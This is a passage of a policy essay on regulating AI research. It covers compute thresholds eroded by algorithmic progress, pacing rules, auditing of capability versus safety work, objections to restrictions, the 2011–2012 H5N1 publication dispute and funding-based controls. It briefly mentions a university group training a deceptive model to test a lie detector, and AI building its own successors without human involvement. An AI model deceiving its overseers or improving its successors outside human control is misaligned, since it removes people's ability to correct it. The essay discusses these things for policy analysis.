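Protecting AI research would weaken some controls on dangerous AI, mainly limits on how much computing power a developer may use. If anyone may publish a way to train models with less computing power, people who evade the limits can do more with the computers they have. Protecting small experiments, such as the deceptive model that the three university researchers trained, would weaken controls much less. A large company's research is the hardest kind to protect safely, because it can look just like work on the company's next product.

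### Better algorithms and limits on computing power

Many proposals control AI by counting the operations in a training run, but regulators care about what the finished model can do. Better algorithms weaken the connection between the two, and researchers have estimated how quickly.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many tests on one scale to compare models from different years, and estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^25 operations today would take 10^25 ÷ 6², or about 2.8 × 10^23, in two years. Sanders and Casar's pause, which starts at 10^25, would no longer cover a model with that ability.

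*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with much lower limits. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval for those above 10^22, and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The table assumes each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

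| Years from now | Operations needed for the same ability | Time on 16 chips | Status under the draft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 50 years | Banned |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 8 years | Banned |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 17 months | Needs approval |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 12 weeks | Needs approval |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10^21 | 2 weeks | Unregulated |

A government could respond by lowering its threshold sixfold every year, but graduate students would soon need licenses. Scher and colleagues would restrict research on algorithms instead. The illustrative clause would prevent a government from using the new AI act to do that. If a university group published a method that cut training costs tenfold, everyone would immediately gain the equivalent of about 15 months of normal progress.

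Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, strengthened this argument on December 4, 2026, when he wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in what models can do in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which is the threshold for frontier models in California's and New York's laws.

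Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, drew the same conclusion for policy. *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. That would help, but if algorithms improve sixfold a year, a tenfold cut in the threshold offsets only about 15 months of progress. McCandlish also expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the algorithm research, even if training runs don't grow much.

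The sixfold figure could be too low or too high. The LessWrong post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* gives a rate ten times higher for developers who are catching up with the frontier, though the discussion of it includes reasons to think that rate is an overestimate. But Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, a new design saves about 10% at 10^20 operations but makes a run of 10^25 four times more efficient. If most improvements work like this, someone with 16 chips gains less than the table suggests, and a limit on computing power stays effective for longer.

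There is also a way to slow algorithmic progress without censoring anyone. Researchers need computers to find out which of their ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45.

If a company kept the same staff but had half the computing power for experiments, it would progress at 0.5^0.45, or about 73%, of its former speed. With a tenth of the computing power, it would progress at about 35%. The exponent of 0.45 is only one modeler's choice, but it suggests that limiting experimental computing could slow the largest laboratories considerably while leaving everyone free to publish. The limit would not slow progress from ideas that need little testing.

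### "Research" as a label

The second argument against a broad protection, raised by limits on experimental computing, is that a company can call almost anything research, including the training run for its next product. Anthropic is testing a rule that depends on a similar label. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on Tech Trenches, a software engineer's blog, objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety.

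Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants legislation that includes a "speed limit" to prevent AI from building its own successors without human involvement. Every frontier company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, with high uncertainty. The delay would be even shorter if companies could avoid the wait by relabeling capability work as safety work.

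Researchers who want a slowdown have tried to write a definition of capability work that companies can't evade. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) start by observing that counting all of a company's work as capability work would be simple and impossible to game. They then exclude some categories of work, partly so that companies can spend the rest of their computing power on safety. They would rather count harmless work as capability work than miss something that speeds up AI.

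Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would also include work that improves both safety and capabilities. Companies would log what their chips did, sort the work into categories and publish the totals, and an outside auditor would check them. In their example of a company under no limits, capability research takes 64% of the computing and other research 4%. They think extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6%, even if the company tried to cheat, but they concede that capability work is hard to define precisely.

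This approach would leave most outside researchers alone. Westover and Sheffield treat work that needs little computing as negligible, and the university group's small model needs very little. A drafter could answer most of the loophole argument by protecting all research below a computing threshold and giving regulators more power above it. The argument about algorithms is harder to answer with a threshold, because a small laboratory could discover a method that makes everybody's computers more useful.

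### Four objections to restricting research

Opponents of research restrictions reply first that safety work needs the same methods as dangerous work. This is true of experiments on deceptive models and tests that break safeguards, but much less true of efficiency research. To find out whether its lie detector works, the university group doesn't need a cheaper way to train giant models, so a ban limited to cheaper training methods would not affect its project. Cheaper training does help large safety experiments, but it also helps all other AI training.

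The second objection is that **secrecy hides errors and favors insiders**. The METR report on Anthropic's accelerating research gives both sides some support. Anthropic removed parts of it before publication. In an explanation reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defends them because the details were commercially sensitive and might amount to "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that the deletions included some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk.

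Outsiders therefore have to take an important conclusion partly on trust, which is the harm predicted in the objection. Tadepalli disputes METR's estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration and puts AI's share below half. Releasing more of the data would help settle the dispute. But Anthropic made the redactions voluntarily, and a law protecting people who want to publish wouldn't make a company release anything. A ban on publishing would mostly restrict universities, since companies already keep their most valuable methods to themselves.

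Companies can also publish measurements without the methods behind them. OpenAI released figures showing how well its models predict text, although OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* acknowledges that this gives competitors a clearer picture of its progress. Anthropic responded with its own figures. Such figures help regulators judge the pace of development, and nobody can use them to train a better model.

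Some people who want very strict control of AI would go further and make publication compulsory. AI Futures Project's *Plan A* is a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040 and make all AI research public. The reasoning, as Cotra (2026) explains in *Total research transparency would be nice*, is that if the United States and China can see each other's research, they can discuss anything that worries them and agree to ban it. Publication would then help officials decide what to restrict.

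Plan A depends on governments monitoring every collection of chips large enough to make the published methods dangerous. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) argues that Kaplan's figures undermine this assumption, because unmonitored chips may already be enough or soon will be. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Kaplan's statement covers most of the year's Claude models and that the strongest may have needed more chips. Even if Nesov is right, governments would have to monitor smaller and smaller collections as the published methods improved.

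The third objection is that **bans push work abroad**. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the American lead. They learn from American models, stolen secrets, proven efficiency gains and published techniques. If American researchers published less, Chinese laboratories would have less to copy, which weakens the objection for frontier models.

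The objection is stronger for small experiments, which researchers can move to another country with little more than a laptop and a rented server. A national ban on deceptive models would probably drive the country's safety researchers abroad without stopping the experiments. The objection is also stronger if the slowdown has to last for years. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take longer than the whole American lead over China, so he expects the United States would need an international agreement.

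The last objection is that **nobody can separate safety research from capability research**. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers, began largely as safety research. OpenAI then used it to make ChatGPT, and it became a standard way of making models more useful. A regulator that allowed safety methods and banned capability methods would have had to put it in both categories.

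Westover and Sheffield accept that the boundary is fuzzy and choose to err on the side of restriction. That is reasonable when a company must count an experiment against its capability budget as a result, but much harder to defend when the penalty is up to 20 years in prison, as under Sanders and Casar's bill.

### The bird-flu papers

Biologists had a similar dispute in 2011. H5N1 bird flu has killed roughly half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads between people. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison each wanted to know whether it could start spreading easily between people, so their teams experimented on ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Fouchier's team gave the virus several mutations and then passed it from ferret to ferret until it spread through the air. Kawaoka's team put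 a mutated H5 gene into the 2009 pandemic flu virus, and the resulting virus also spread between ferrets.

The National Institutes of Health had paid for both projects. In December 2011 its advisers, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board had no power to forbid publication, but the authors and journals held the papers back while the discussion continued. In January 2012, flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in this kind of experiment, which they later extended to about a year.

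Health officials and vaccine researchers needed the redacted details, but nobody had a system for sending the information to them and keeping it from everyone else. In February, experts at a World Health Organization meeting favored publishing both papers in full after a delay. In March, the American board examined revised manuscripts and changed its advice, voting unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

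The Dutch government told Fouchier that sending his manuscript to an American journal was an export of sensitive technology and required a license under the EU's rules on goods with both civilian and military uses. He applied under protest and got the license in April. Erasmus Medical Center then went to court to establish that he hadn't needed one. In 2013 a Dutch court sided with the government, interpreting the exception for basic scientific research narrowly. An appeals court set that judgment aside in 2015 without deciding whether scientists need a license to publish such work.

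The dispute partly supports researchers, because experts reviewed the same experiments twice in four months and reached opposite conclusions about publication. A regulator deciding alone, with less information, would hardly do better. The dispute also supports the case for review. The researchers clarified their results during the delay, including that Fouchier's virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air, and both papers appeared within about six months of the first recommendation.

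Nobody is known to have made a weapon from either flu paper. That doesn't prove publication was safe, because few people would try and nobody knows how many might in future. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, since using a flu paper requires a laboratory, virus samples and considerable skill, not just computers.

### Control through funding

The United States has since controlled this kind of research mainly through federal funding. In March 2012, while the dispute continued, the government adopted a policy requiring extra review of federally funded work on 15 listed pathogens and toxins if it involved any of seven kinds of experiment. In October 2014 it stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and in December 2017 it resumed that funding under a special review process.

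President Trump's Executive Order 14292, signed on May 5, 2025, went further. It ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. (Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities.) It also required agencies to suspend federally funded research of this kind in the United States until the White House science office had written a new policy. The office missed its 120-day deadline.

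The order's penalties also involve funding: institutions that want federal life-science grants must accept that, after a violation, they can lose their funding and be ineligible for such grants for up to five years. For research without federal funding, the order called only for a strategy and for proposals to Congress where officials lacked authority. Some rules apply regardless of funding source, notably the criminal laws on possessing certain dangerous pathogens, but they control the organisms more than the ideas.

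A clause that says officials may not "prohibit" research would still let them deny it funding, because refusing a grant does not prohibit the research. The illustrative clause also bars officials from "penalizing" research. A university could invoke that word if an agency canceled its unrelated grants because of one deceptive model, but probably not if the agency just declined to fund the model. Even then, the clause restricts only what officials do under the new AI act, and agencies award most research grants under other laws.

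The Constitution partly fills this gap for publication. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court let the government refuse to pay for abortion counseling in a family planning program, because choosing what to fund is different from suppressing the alternative. But in 2013 it held that the government may not use grants to control what recipients say outside the program it is paying for. A federal trial judge ruled in 1991 that the National Institutes of Health couldn't require Stanford University to get approval before publishing preliminary results of research on an artificial heart device. None of these cases gives anyone a right to receive a grant or run an experiment.

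A drafter could add that no agency may make a grant conditional on the recipient giving up AI research that the grant doesn't fund. Congress could still choose which experiments to support. The rule would matter most to universities, since the largest AI companies can pay for their own experiments. Without it, a government trying to reduce AI risk could end up stopping small academic projects while large commercial ones continued.

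### Delay, redaction, review and short lists

There are several ways to manage publication short of a ban. One is delay, which works best when someone can fix the problem in the meantime, such as a flaw in a test environment. It works less well for training methods, which have no flaw to fix. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, holding back every method for six months would keep outsiders behind by a factor of √6, or about 2.4. Limits on computing power would still become less effective at the same rate, but six months later.

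**Redaction** suits papers in which the dangerous details are separate from the finding. For example, a report on a biology test can leave out the model's answer. Redaction suits papers on training methods less well, because the details are usually the finding. It also requires a way to give the full version to people with a good reason to see it, which the biologists lacked in 2012. AI researchers could set up such a system in advance, but if the leading companies ran it, they would gain another advantage over everyone else.

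**Review by scientists** brings in people who can judge whether a result is new or useful to an attacker. The H5N1 board could reconsider its decision because it was only advice. If the decision had been binding, the researchers would have needed an appeal or a lawsuit to change it. The weakness of an advisory system is that an author who disagrees can publish anyway. That would be acceptable for most AI papers, because few researchers want to help someone cause a disaster, and those who do won't submit their work for review.

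The narrowest option is to restrict only **a short list of methods**. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose a version of this for AI research. They would first define the point at which automated AI research poses severe risks. If companies passed that point, the government would encourage them to move resources from the riskiest research to safety or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Fist and colleagues aren't certain that slowing AI would do more good than harm, so they want any intervention to target only work that could lead to serious and irreversible damage.

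The US policy of March 2012 shows that a government can write such a list for biology, although the policy covered only federally funded work. A list for AI would be harder to write, because training methods have no equivalent of species names and a new method may not resemble anything on the list. If the list restricted publication, it would also have to survive strict scrutiny. A list of a few precisely described methods would be more likely to do so than a restriction on "research that advances AI".
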